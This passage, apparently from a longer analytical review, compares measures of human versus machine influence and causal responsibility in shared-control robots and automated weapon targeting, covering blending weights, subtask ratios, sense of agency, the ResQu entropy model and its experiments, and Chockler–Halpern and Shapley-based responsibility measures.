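*Average α* is the machine's weight averaged over time, so the person's average weight is 1 minus that. *Time under human command* is the share of time in which the person gives any input. It can be nearly the same under two methods even when the person's average weight differs. People using SAPS with the real arm gave input for 44.3% of the time under takeover and 45.4% under equal blending. Their average weight over the whole task was 44% under takeover but about 23% under equal blending, because blending gave them only half the weight while they were active.

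*Share of commands* is the number of human commands divided by the total number of commands. *Number of interventions* is how many times the person stepped in. A tap on the stick and a minute of steering each count as one intervention, so this measure is most useful together with the length of each intervention. Genua and colleagues used a related measure of effort, adding up how far the user pushed the joystick during the task.

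The *share of orders carried out unchanged* compares what the person ordered with what the machine did. With continuous steering, almost every command changes slightly, so someone has to decide how large a change counts. One way to measure the change is by the angle between the person's command and the executed one, which Collier and colleagues call the disagreement angle. If the person steers forwards and the machine steers left at the same speed, the angle is 18 degrees with α at 0.25, 45 degrees at 0.5 and 72 degrees at 0.75. If both steer the same way, the angle is zero at every α, which avoids one of the problems with using α alone. The angle doesn't reflect changes in speed or force, so it would still be zero if the machine halved the force of every punch without changing its direction.

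*Share of subtasks* counts pieces of work instead of seconds or signals. Chen and colleagues call it the Subtask Allocation Ratio, or SAR:

SAR = number of subtasks mainly under human control ÷ total number of subtasks.

They also give a continuous version, which replaces the yes-or-no count with the average weight given to the person's commands during each subtask. It then averages across subtasks, so a two-second choice of target counts as much as a minute of drilling.

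Ten people with no experience of this kind of remote control used the robot to drill holes in a concrete plate. The researchers divided the job into choosing the target, bringing the drill close, aligning it, drilling and withdrawing it. They then gave the person more of these subtasks, adding one at a time in that order. The robot alone succeeded in 96% of attempts. The success rate was 88% when the person did the first two subtasks, 72% when they also aligned the drill, and 53% when they did everything. Alignment was clearly the hard part, since the average tilt of the holes rose from 3 degrees to more than 12 once people did it themselves.

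The study gives three good reasons not to treat SAR as a measure of influence.

Different divisions of work can have the same SAR. In the sequence above, the SAR was 0.6 after the person took over alignment, and the success rate was 72%. In the main experiment the SAR was also 0.6, but the person withdrew the drill and the robot aligned it. The success rate was 82%, and the average tilt was only 2.2 degrees. Some of the difference may be because the main experiment also gave operators more freedom to recover from mistakes. Chen and colleagues advise reading SAR together with the list of who did what.

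SAR also depends on how finely someone divides the job. The study's main experiment splits drilling into five subtasks, and a person does three of them, so the SAR is 0.6. A simpler breakdown of shared-control drilling in the same study leaves out choosing the target and withdrawing the drill. A person does only one of the remaining three subtasks, so the SAR is 0.33.

The person's value can also change while SAR stays the same. In good conditions, the robot alone scored 96% and the shared arrangement 82%. When the researchers covered 75% of the relevant view, the robot alone fell to 33% and the shared arrangement to 73%. SAR was 0.6 in both cases, but involving a person lowered the score by 14 percentage points in good conditions and raised it by 40 when the view was covered.

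### Six figures for one bout

A hypothetical 60-second boxing match shows how far the measures can diverge. The operator orders all 20 strikes and is active for 24 seconds, spread over 12 separate periods. The machine issues 3,000 balance commands and alters two of the strikes. If the work is divided into four subtasks, the operator chooses and times the strikes, while the machine performs them and keeps balance.

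| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of strikes ordered | 20 ÷ 20 | 100% | Who decided that the robot should strike? |
| Orders carried out unchanged | 18 ÷ 20 | 90% | How closely did the robot follow its orders? |
| Share of subtasks | 2 ÷ 4 | 50% | How many of the listed jobs did the operator have? |
| Time under human command | 24 ÷ 60 | 40% | For how much of the bout did the operator give input? |
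| Share of commands | 20 ÷ 3,020 | 0.7% | Who sent most of the signals? |
| Number of interventions | Count of active spells | 12 | How often did the operator step in? |

All six figures are correct. A manufacturer could cite the 0.7% figure to advertise an autonomous boxer and the 100% figure to blame the operator after an injury.

The share of commands is the easiest measure to change without changing the fight. If the balance controller runs twice as fast, it issues 6,000 commands, and the operator's share falls to 0.3%. If the log instead records the position of the operator's stick 50 times a second during the 24 active seconds, it contains 1,200 human commands, and the share rises to 29%. The share helps in estimating how much data to store, but it is of little use for judging control.

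Time under human command has a different problem, because it doesn't count decisions to hold back. An operator who spends the other 36 seconds watching for an opening may be exercising a great deal of judgement by not punching, but gets the same 40% as one who looks away.

Average α describes this bout poorly because the work is divided by layer. Throughout the bout, the operator chooses the strikes (α = 0) and the automated routines control the joints (α = 1). Setting α to 0 when the operator was active and 1 otherwise would give an average of 0.6, which describes neither layer.

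The 100% is the most relevant figure for the decision to strike, and the 90% for whether the robot did as it was told. But 90% is an average, and if the only punch that injured someone was one of the two that the machine altered, an investigator needs the record of that punch. The size of the change also matters, because the machine may have shortened a hook by two centimetres or turned a blow to the chest into a blow to the head.

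None of the six shows how the fight would have gone without the operator. That requires comparing outcomes, which information-theoretic measures can do on average over many fights.

### Feeling in control

Psychologists use the term *sense of agency* for a person's feeling that they are causing what happens. Collier and colleagues tested how it changes with α by having 24 people guide a robot arm to a small can without knowing how much help they were getting. After trials at five levels of α, from 0 to 1, the participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm".

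Participants felt less in control as the machine's weight rose from 0 to 1, with most of the change in the middle of the range. When the weight differed by 0.1 between two trials, most participants thought the level of help was the same, but at 0.2 or more, most could tell which trial had more.

Giving the machine more weight improved performance by shortening the arm's path, while people who felt more in control tended to produce longer paths, with a correlation of 0.52. This doesn't mean that feeling in control makes people steer badly, because changing α affects both results. The machine always headed straight for the correct object, so giving it more weight shortened the path. If it had headed for the wrong object, more help could have lengthened the path and reduced felt control at the same time.

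In some trials with a high α, the path was nearly ideal and the score for felt control was still above the neutral point, so the trade-off was not absolute.

The participants then did other grasping tasks with a dial that let them set α themselves. The average setting was at or close to 0.5 in about 54% of 192 trials, near 1 in about 20%, and at 0 in fewer than 5%. The dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of the trials nobody touched it after the start, so these results don't show that people prefer an equal split. Turning a dial while steering an arm is extra work, and it would be harder for someone steering a robot in a fight.

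In Genua and colleagues' study, greater automation did not clearly reduce people's sense of control. The machine's average level of autonomy was 0.68 with their method and 0.23 with the rival method, which waited until the robot was near the goal. Participants rated their control at 5.65 and 5.80 out of 7, respectively, a difference too small to be statistically significant. With only 20 people, this does not prove that the methods felt the same, but it makes a large difference unlikely.

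A third method in that study often pulled the arm towards the wrong object, and participants had to push the joystick more than five times as much as with Genua and colleagues' method. They did the most steering and felt the least in control, at 3.10 out of 7. Felt control may therefore depend less on how much weight the machine's commands get than on whether they oppose the person's. Collier and colleagues' disagreement angle fits this explanation, since larger angles went with lower scores for felt control.

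People may also value control for its own sake. Zhou and colleagues tested SAPS with a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced at controlling robots. With the real arm, SAPS cut his task times by 15.5% and left his success rate unchanged, but he ranked direct control first and found direct control less work. This result comes from one person, who had no training with SAPS.

After an attack that blended human and software commands, investigators might ask the operator whether they felt in control. If these findings carry over to combat, an operator could sincerely say yes because the software happened to steer where they wanted, even if its commands had most of the weight. An operator who had steered against the software all the way to the target might say no, even though the log showed their hand on the stick throughout.

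## How much the person changes the outcome on average

An operator can send many commands without making much difference to what happens. Douer and Meyer's ResQu model measures that difference by how well an outsider could predict the attacks. The outsider knows everything the machine detected, concluded and recommended, but nothing about what the operator did. If the outsider can predict every attack, the operator has added nothing. The attacks depend entirely on the operator if the machine's output doesn't help to predict them. Most cases fall in between, so the model measures how uncertain the outsider still is.

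### From uncertainty to a share

Information theory measures uncertainty by *entropy*. Its unit, the bit, is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An operator who attacks half of the objects they see, without any pattern, is as hard to predict as the coin. One who attacks 90% of them is easier to predict, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, and one who attacks all of them has an entropy of zero. The formula is

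H(X) = −Σ *p*(x) log₂ *p*(x),

where *p*(x) is the probability of each possible action and Σ means adding up the results for all the actions.

*Conditional entropy*, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. If X is the operator's choice and Y is the machine's output, H(X|Y) is the average entropy of the choice given each output, weighted by how often that output occurs.

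ResQu divides the uncertainty that remains by the uncertainty there was to begin with:

Resp = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z).

Z is the action that finally takes place, and Y is everything the machine measured, inferred and selected. If the operator has the final word, Z always equals the operator's choice, X, and the formula becomes H(X|Y) ÷ H(X). The result ranges from 0, when Y fully determines the operator's choice, to 1, when Y gives no information about it.

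The top of the fraction can also be written as H(X,Y) − H(Y), the uncertainty about both choices together minus the uncertainty about the machine's. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) and *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) misprint it as H(X,Y) − H(X), which can give impossible results. If a machine labels half of all objects as targets and the operator ignores it and attacks a random 10%, the correct share is 100%, but the misprinted formula gives 213%. The misprint does not seem to have affected the published results. With the settings of the second laboratory experiment described below, the correct formula reproduces the predicted share of 73%, while the misprinted one gives 48%.

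### Two operators who approve every attack

In an example with invented numbers, a machine labels 300 of every 1,000 objects as targets, and the weapon fires only with the operator's approval. The first operator attacks 270 of those 300 objects and 35 of the 700 that the machine did not label. The second operator attacks 297 of the 300 and none of the other 700.

| | First operator | Second operator |
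| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks when the machine's label is "target" | 90% | 99% |
| Attacks otherwise | 5% | 0% |
| Attacks overall | 30.5% | 29.7% |
| Uncertainty before learning the label | 0.887 bits | 0.878 bits |
| Uncertainty after learning the label | 0.341 bits | 0.024 bits |
| Operator's share | 38% | 3% |

For the first operator, the remaining uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.469 + 0.7 × 0.286 = 0.341 bits. The entropy is 0.469 bits for a choice that goes one way 90% of the time and 0.286 bits for one that goes one way 95% of the time. Dividing 0.341 by 0.887 gives 38%.

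No attack could happen without the second operator's approval, but their share is only about 3% because their decisions were almost entirely predictable from the machine's labels. A device that automatically approved every label would have produced nearly the same attacks.

Douer and Meyer cite an extreme case that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre described in 2015. An operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise a weapon every time a light comes on. The operator is in the loop, but has no information other than the light, and so never has a reason to refuse.

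### How the share falls as the machine improves

The share in the example comes from what the operators did. To predict a share before anyone uses the weapon, a designer needs to know how well the person and the machine each tell targets from other objects. Psychologists and engineers measure this as *detection sensitivity*, or d′ ("d-prime").

Suppose targets give off more heat than harmless objects on average, but the two groups overlap. The measure d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the groups look the same by heat. A detector that classifies anything hotter than the midpoint between the averages as a target is right 69% of the time when d′ is 1, and 87% of the time when d′ is 2.3.

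The threshold for flagging an object as a target is a separate choice. A lower threshold catches more targets but also flags more harmless objects, so the best setting depends on how common targets are and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

Douer and Meyer used these ideas to model a simplified weapon that finds every object and labels it as a target or a non-target. The operator uses the label and their own evidence to decide whether to attack. In the basic model, the operator and the machine weigh mistakes the same way but measure unrelated properties of the object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic emissions. The operator also knows how reliable the machine is and makes the best possible use of its labels.

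Such an operator needs less evidence of their own when the label is reliable. If a fifth of all objects are targets, a "target" label raises the probability that an object is a target to 36% when the machine is right 69% of the time, and to 63% when it is right 87% of the time. In the second case, the operator attacks unless they see fairly strong evidence that the object is not a target. As labels become more reliable, the operator's choices increasingly match the machine's.

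The results depend largely on the ratio of the machine's d′ to the operator's.

| Machine's d′ compared with the operator's | Operator's share |
| --- | --- |
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60% to 80% |
| Equal, both high | 40% to 60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0% |

When the operator and the machine are both poor at the task, the machine's label is too unreliable to change the operator's mind often, so the operator's share is higher than when both are good. An operator can therefore have a large share and still be wrong much of the time.

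The operator's share also rises if they weigh mistakes very differently from the machine's designers. If the machine's d′ is three times the operator's, the operator's share is below 10% when their criteria are similar, but between 40% and 50% when the criteria differ by a factor of more than ten. The machine is still much better at telling objects apart, but it may, for example, flag anything slightly suspicious because its designers feared missing a target. An operator who fears killing a civilian has good reason to refuse many of those attacks.

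### Why in the loop and on the loop can score the same

In Douer and Meyer's analysis, a weapon that needs the operator's consent gives the operator the same share as one that attacks unless the operator vetoes it. In both designs, the operator sees the machine's label, looks at their own evidence and decides whether the weapon should attack. They can also order an attack on an object that the machine did not label. The designs differ only in which decision requires pressing a button, which doesn't affect the formula as long as the operator always decides and always has time to press it.

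Douer and Meyer note that this result does not account for time. When the operator does not respond, the two designs produce different attacks, as the earlier example of 1,000 proposed targets showed, and the operator's share also differs. Suppose the first operator from the table is too busy to look at a random half of the objects that the machine labels as targets. If attacks require consent, the unexamined objects are not attacked, and the operator's share is 76%. If attacks go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, the share is 32%.

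The operator did the same work in both cases. Their share is higher under consent because the outsider cannot predict which attacks will lapse, and the formula counts that unpredictability as the operator's contribution. It does not distinguish an attack the operator refused from one they never looked at. The model assumes that no information gets lost inside the system, which rules out a broken link, but a busy or distracted operator could still get a high score for missing requests.

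### Sixty students and two machines

Douer and Meyer had 60 students at Tel Aviv University act as factory inspectors to test whether real people behave like the model's rational operator. Each item was a rectangle on a screen, which the student had to accept or reject. Defective items made up 40% of the total and were taller on average than good ones, but the heights of the two groups overlapped. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified the item. Students gained one point for a correct decision, lost one point for rejecting a good item, and lost two points for accepting a defective one.

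The researchers set the students' d′ by changing how much the two groups of rectangles overlapped. Half of the students had a d′ of 1, and the other half had a d′ of 2.3. Each student did 100 trials with a weak machine (d′ of 1) and 100 with a strong one (d′ of 2.3). The first 50 trials with each machine were mainly for practice.

| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share |
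| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

As the model predicts, students relied less on the weak machine than on the strong one, and the better judges relied less on either machine than the poorer judges did. Three of the four measured shares were within 13 percentage points of the prediction.

The exception was the poor judges with the strong machine, whose share should have been 12% but was 46%. Douer and Meyer attribute most of this gap to students overestimating their own ability compared with the machine's. The students noticed that this machine was better than the other one, but still gave its output too little weight.

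The students' extra influence made the results worse. The students and the strong machine together had a d′ of 2.0, while the machine alone had 2.3, so these students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and obeying the light. If both kinds of mistake were equally common, the students and the machine together would be right 84% of the time, and the machine alone 87%. A larger human share therefore doesn't show that control is better.

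In the missile experiments described earlier, people deferred too much instead. One likely reason for the difference is that the students could still see the rectangle while they decided. They also learned after every trial whether they had been right. An operator who waits days for a damage assessment would find it harder to learn how much to trust a machine.

### A machine that flags too much

The second experiment tested the model's less obvious prediction, that people should take more control when a machine is set to weigh mistakes differently than they do. The thirty students who took part all had a d′ of 1. Both machines had a d′ of 2.3, but one used the threshold that the students should have used, while the other used a much lower one.

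The second machine caught 99.6% of the defective items but also flagged 65% of the good ones. Its red light came on in about 80% of trials and was right only 51% of the time. Its green light was right 99% of the time.

With the matching machine, the model predicted a share of 12%, but the students' share was 43%, close to the 46% in the first experiment. With the machine that flagged too much, the model predicted 73% and their share was 85%. The students' judgments of items with a red light almost exactly matched the model's recommendations. They should also have accepted nearly every item with a green light, but they continued to second-guess it.

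A military machine that flags almost everything would similarly leave most of the sorting to its operator. The operator would have a large share but also a heavy workload, and the model has no term for how long each decision takes.

Across the six combinations in the two experiments, the correlation between the predicted and measured shares was 0.98. This is good evidence that the model can rank arrangements by how much people will contribute. It is weaker evidence that the exact percentages are right, because a correlation can be high even when predictions are consistently too low at one end of the scale, and two of the six predictions were more than 30 points too low. The participants were mostly engineering undergraduates making a simple choice, so an army would need its own measurements before relying on the predictions for a weapon.

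### How responsible people felt

After using each machine, the students in both experiments rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, the poor judges gave themselves an average of 4.3 with the weak machine and 2.5 with the strong one. The good judges gave themselves 4.9 and 3.9. After the researchers put the ratings and the measured shares on a common scale, the ratings followed the shares closely.

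But the students may not have been judging their own contribution directly. In a statistical analysis, their ratings depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had actually contributed. After an attack, an operator who wrongly believed that a targeting system was excellent might sincerely report having had little influence, even if their own decisions had changed many of the outcomes.

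The students also rated how responsible another person would be in the same situation. With the weak machine, they gave that person an average of 5.9, higher than either group had given itself. Douer and Meyer treat the ratings for self and others as similar because the difference disappeared after rescaling. But rescaling can remove a real difference in level, and the questions were worded differently, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

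Douer and colleagues nevertheless cite the same laboratory work as showing that people hold others more responsible than themselves, but the laboratory paper's current text does not support that claim. Their own study, in an Israeli cheese factory, gives a more concrete example of how much blame can differ from average influence.

### The operator at the dairy

The factory has 30 milk containers, each with a sensor that shows when it is empty. When a sensor shows that a container is empty, an operator in the control room presses a button to start cleaning it. About once a month, a short circuit makes a container that still has milk in it appear empty, and the cleaning fluid ruins the milk. There are nearly 3,900 true alerts for each false one, so an alert is 99.975% likely to be right.

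The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator thinks an alert is false, the container is 99.775% likely to be empty. The operator can walk to the container, climb a ladder and look inside, which costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was true. Cleaning a container that isn't empty costs 5,040 shekels. When the operator doubts the alert, checking therefore costs about 748 shekels on average, and cleaning without checking costs about 11.

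An operator who wants to minimise losses should always obey the alert. The machine's output then completely determines what the operator does, so the operator's share is zero.

Five people at the factory read a story about a worker who obeyed a false alert and caused a loss of 10,000 shekels. A control-room operator thought the worker in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker held that worker fully or almost fully responsible. When the loss was smaller and the alert seemed more plausible, the supervisor and the two managers were more lenient but still held the worker partly responsible.

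The researchers call these answers anecdotal because only one person in each job replied. They still warn that managers may blame operators who were right to trust the machine.

The average share of zero describes the routine convincingly, but it doesn't settle whether the operator in the story acted well. The shift supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and a full container normally lasts four hours, so the supervisor thought the operator should have called to ask. Calling about every alert would make little sense, because the average alert carries an expected loss of only about 1.3 shekels in spoiled milk, but calling about a container that had just been filled might well have been sensible. The average share treats all alerts alike, so judging this one requires a measure for a single decision.

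### A coin, a careful checker and a rare veto

The formula also produces strange results for individual operators. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin to decide each attack has a share of 100%, because the machine's output doesn't help predict the coin. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends has a share of zero, because the outsider can predict each decision perfectly. If an operator attacks everything, there is no uncertainty to divide, and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

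Douer and Meyer's distinction between theoretical and measured shares partly solves the problem of an operator who decides by coin toss. The theoretical share assumes a rational operator, who would not do this. If the theoretical share is 12% and the share measured from the log is 100%, something is clearly wrong. But this comparison requires knowing how good both the person and the machine are, and without it the 100% would look like complete human control.

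Careful operators can have the opposite problem. Suppose 30% of objects are targets, and the operator and the machine are each right 99% of the time, with independent mistakes. The operator examines every object and never looks at the machine's label. The operator could do the job without the machine, but their share is only 16%. If both are right 99.9% of the time, the operator's share falls to 2%.

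This happens because ResQu measures *unique* contribution, the part of the outcome that the machine's output does not already predict. When the person and the machine both judge well and agree, the agreement doesn't count towards the person's share. Douer and Meyer interpret the low share to mean that the person made little difference, because the same outcome would have occurred without them. That is correct if the machine would otherwise have acted by itself. But if the weapon cannot fire without consent, every attack needed the operator's approval, and the low share doesn't reflect that. The same problem arose with the boxing robot, where many of the hits needed both the press and the timing routine.

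A share near zero cannot show that an operator was careless. An operator who checks carefully and one who approves every label without looking can both have a share of 2% or less. An investigator would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as results from exercises in which wrong targets were secretly inserted.

Rare vetoes barely affect the score either, because entropy depends on how often the person departs from the machine's recommendation, not on what is at stake. Suppose a machine labels 3,000 of 10,000 objects as targets, and the operator approves all but three of them. If those three were schools full of children, the operator has prevented three disasters but has a share of only 0.4%. The share would be the same if the operator had refused three tanks at random.

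In Douer and Meyer's weapon model, a rational operator who considers wrongful attacks very harmful will refuse more often, which can increase the operator's share. But once the operator has decided which attacks to refuse, the stakes have no further effect on that share. An army that wants to know whether its reviewers are worth having should therefore count the wrongful attacks they prevented and the valid targets they rejected, and weigh the consequences of both.

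The share also covers only the person whose choice appears as X. Somebody else decided which objects the machine should recognise and how readily it should label them, and the machine's output reflects those decisions. An operator's share of 3% therefore doesn't mean that people had only 3% of the influence.

Douer and Meyer present their model as a description and do not recommend a particular share. They recognise that giving people a more central role can mean making less use of a capable machine. The figure measures only causal responsibility, not moral or legal responsibility. They argue that it can show where an operator's duties do not match their real influence. It does this well when the person has no independent information, like the operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on, but less reliably when the person and the machine reach the same conclusion separately.

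### When the operator's share changes

To calculate a share from a log, an investigator has to assume that the probabilities stayed much the same over time (*stationarity*) and that averages from one long record match the averages across all the ways the system could have behaved (*ergodicity*). The investigator also has to assume that the log is long enough to represent the conditions.

A short log can be misleading even in stable conditions. If an operator approves 100 "target" labels in a row, their measured refusal rate is zero. But an operator with an independent 3% chance of refusing each label would still approve 100 in a row about one time in 20. With 30% of objects labelled as targets and no other attacks, that refusal rate would give a share of about 7%.

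Changing conditions cause a different error. Suppose an operator behaves like the first operator in the table when fresh, with a share of 38%, and like the second when tired, with a share of 3%. If each pattern covers half of the shift, the combined log gives a share of 24%, which describes neither half. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, recommend restricting the calculation to stable periods where possible. Otherwise, they suggest testing how much the result changes under different assumptions and treating the result with caution.

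This is a serious limitation in combat because an enemy who discovers what the machine mistakes for a target can put out decoys and make its labels less reliable within a day. Operators also change as they learn, get tired, or lose confidence after a bad mistake.

Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, extended this line of work to decisions in which conditions change over time. Instead of entropy, they used *causation strength*, a measure of how strongly one thing influences another, and applied it to a choice between two categories. They found that a machine needs high detection sensitivity to have much influence on a person, but that this is not enough, because a person who is also good at the task is unlikely to abandon their original judgement, however good the machine is.

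They also found that the person's causal responsibility can be very sensitive to changes in the person's ability, for example through fatigue, and called this a "Responsibility Cliff". Douer and Meyer's predictions for the student inspectors, which come from the older model, suggest how large such a change could be. A person with a d′ of 2.3 who uses an equally good machine would have a 47% share of the responsibility. If exhaustion reduced the person's d′ to 1, that share would fall to 12%, even if the machine, the rules and the approval button stayed the same.

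The students' results suggest that a tired operator might not accept such a small share. Students with a d′ of 1 took a 46% share with the strong machine, almost the same as the 47% that would have suited a much better judge. If tired operators behave similarly, their measured share could stay high while their decisions got worse, and the log would not show the decline.

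## The person's share in one past action

After a strike kills the wrong people, investigators need to know how much the operator contributed to that strike, and an average over thousands of others is little help. The ResQu formula can't be applied to a single event because it uses entropy, which depends on how often each action occurs, and one event provides only one label, one observation and one decision. The operator's own average from other days doesn't help either, because the same person can contribute very different amounts to two decisions made an hour apart.

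Douer and Meyer therefore proposed two further measures for single events in which the person's decision determined what happened. The first is the share of the judgement that came from the person's own evidence, and the second is how reasonable the chosen action was. If the machine decided and acted entirely by itself, like a car that brakes without its driver, they put the person's contribution at zero. That rule is too simple for a weapon with a human on the loop, because a person who could have stopped the attack may have affected the outcome by not intervening.

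### One object, two opinions

Douer and Meyer's example concerns a general alarm system, but it also fits a weapon that labels objects. Of every 1,000 objects, 200 are targets. The machine labels 139 of the 200 targets (69.5%) and 54 of the 800 harmless objects (6.8%) as targets. The operator observes a different property, such as heat, on a scale where harmless objects average 0 and targets average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

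The machine labels an object as a target. The operator gets a reading of −1.5, which is low even for a harmless object, and refuses to attack. The object turns out to be a target.

Three estimates of the probability that it was a target matter here:

- From the machine's label alone, the probability is 139 ÷ (139 + 54) = 72%.
- A reading of −1.5 is about 29 times as likely from a harmless object as from a target (the probability densities are 0.1295 and 0.0044). From the reading alone, the odds of 200 to 800 fall to about 7 to 800, or 1%.
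- With both pieces of evidence, the odds of 139 to 54 fall to about 4.8 to 54, or 8%. This assumes that the machine's mistakes and the operator's are unrelated.

The person's share of the judgement is

share = D(both, machine) ÷ [D(both, machine) + D(both, person)],

where D is the distance between two estimates. The further the combined estimate is from the machine's, the larger the person's share. Douer and Meyer use the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which is 0 for identical estimates and 1 for completely incompatible ones:

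D(P, Q) = √(H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] ÷ 2).

H is entropy, as before, and M is the midpoint between the two estimates.

| Estimates compared | Their entropies | Entropy of the midpoint | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sources (8%) and machine alone (72%) | 0.403 and 0.858 | 0.971 | 0.583 |
| Both sources (8%) and person alone (1%) | 0.403 and 0.071 | 0.262 | 0.159 |

The operator's share of the judgement is 0.583 ÷ (0.583 + 0.159) = 79%. It is this high, even though the machine is the better detector, because this particular reading was so strong.

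For the same machine and a rational operator, the average ResQu share is only about 42%. The two figures measure different things, but the single-event share also varies a lot with the reading. If the reading had been 1.5, the operator's evidence alone would have implied a 44% chance of a target, and both sources together would have implied 89%. The operator's share would have been 30%.

The ratio doesn't show how large the two distances are. If both are tiny, the person and the machine would each have reached nearly the same conclusion alone, whatever the person's share. Douer and Meyer therefore recommend reporting the distances along with the ratio.

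The 79% is also a benchmark for a rational person, since it is calculated by combining the evidence in the best way. An operator who never looked at the heat reading and refused because they always refuse at the end of a shift would get the same score.

### A reasonable decision that proved wrong

The second measure brings in the consequences. In the example, a correct decision of either kind earns 10 points, attacking a harmless object costs 10, and missing a target costs 20. (The paper drops the minus sign from the last payoff when it sets up the example, which would reward the operator for missing a target, but its calculation uses −20.) With an 8% chance of a target, the expected values are

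attack: 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4

refuse: 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6.

Reasonableness is e raised to the expected value of the chosen action, divided by e raised to the expected value of the best action. Refusing was the best action, so it scores 1. Attacking would have scored e^(−16), or about one in nine million. The operator decided correctly and still lost 20 points, which happens in 8% of such cases.

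The verdict depends on the payoffs. With these payoffs, attacking becomes the better choice once the probability of a target passes 40%, so an operator who had only the machine's label should have attacked. If the penalty for attacking a harmless object were 100 points, the threshold would be 79%, and the label alone would no longer justify an attack. An army using this measure should fix the payoffs before the event, because after a disaster it is easy to choose payoffs to condemn or excuse the operator.

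The score for any action other than the best one also depends on the units of the payoffs. Dividing all the payoffs by 10 raises the score for attacking from almost zero to 20%, and dividing them by 100 raises it to 85%, although the decision is the same. The best action scores 100% in any units. The measure is therefore sound for checking whether someone chose the best action, but it is a poor guide to how bad a mistake was, especially when a missed tank and a dead child are valued on the same scale.

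### Would it have happened anyway?

Another approach is to ask whether the result would have occurred if the person had acted differently. In the example, the weapon would have engaged the target if the operator had approved the attack, so the refusal caused the miss. This is consistent with the other two results, that the refusal rested mostly on the operator's own evidence and that it was reasonable.

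This test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. If the person and the machine can each fire a weapon alone, and both trigger it, the weapon would still have fired had either one not acted. By this test, then, neither caused it to fire.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by measuring how far an action was from making the difference. Their *degree of responsibility* is

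1 ÷ (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the result depended on the person's action. If the action was not a cause at all, the degree is zero. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote was decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. In a win by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so the degree is 1/6.

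The same definition separates two ways of building a weapon.

| | Both must say "fire", and both do | Either can fire, and both do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result if only the person had refused | No attack | Attack |
| *k* for the person | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of the person | 1 | 1/2 |
| Degree of the machine | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sum of the degrees | 200% | 100% |

The total of 200% is correct because degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 100%. Those of the eleven voters add up to 183%. When both the person and the machine had to agree, either could have prevented the attack alone, so the responsibility of one does not reduce that of the other.

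A veto works like the first design. The attack needs the machine to choose it and the operator not to veto it, so each has a degree of 1 if the veto was working. If the link was down, the operator could not have changed the result and has a degree of zero. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the similar example of a car that braked at a yellow light in front of a lorry. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the collision and was not responsible for it in this sense.

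Timing can also change a person's degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern describe two children who throw rocks at a bottle, either of which would break it. If the rocks hit together, each child has a degree of 1/2. If one rock hits first, the child who threw the other has a degree of zero. The first child's degree is then 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the analyst accepts a hypothetical case in which the second child throws accurately and still misses. Similarly, if either the operator or the machine can fire a weapon, a machine command that arrives a few milliseconds before the operator's could lower the operator's degree from 1/2 to zero, even though the operator made the same decision.

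Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which depends on what a person believed before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and he dies. Only one had a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

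An investigator can also calculate blame from what the person should have believed. A reviewer who approved the school in Minab as a military site would have little blame if the reviewer should have believed the database entry, and much more if the reviewer should have believed what a search for the school's website would have shown. The formula can't be used to choose between these beliefs.

### An even split

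People who want shares that add up to the total often use the *Shapley value*. Economists devised it to divide a surplus that several producers made together, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) recounts. The method adds the participants one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each one's contribution across those orders.

One person and one machine can join a decision in only two orders. If both must approve an attack, it happens only when the second one joins, so the second gets all the credit. If either can fire alone, the first to join gets all the credit. Each participant is first in one order and second in the other, so averaging over the two orders gives each half the credit in both designs.

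The operator's share is 50% in both designs, so an army choosing between them by this figure would miss their most important difference. The operator's refusal alone would have saved the victims in the first design but not in the second. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that values of this kind compare participants within one model, whereas Chockler and Halpern designed their degree of responsibility for comparisons across models.

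The Shapley value also gives a division for the boxing robot, where 40 of the 60 percentage points needed both the button press and the timing routine. It splits those 40 evenly, so the person gets 40 points in total and the routine gets 20. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, prove that no other way of dividing a group's blame has a certain set of desirable properties. Someone who accepts those properties has to accept the even split, but the split is a convention about fairness and adds no information about what caused the punch to land.

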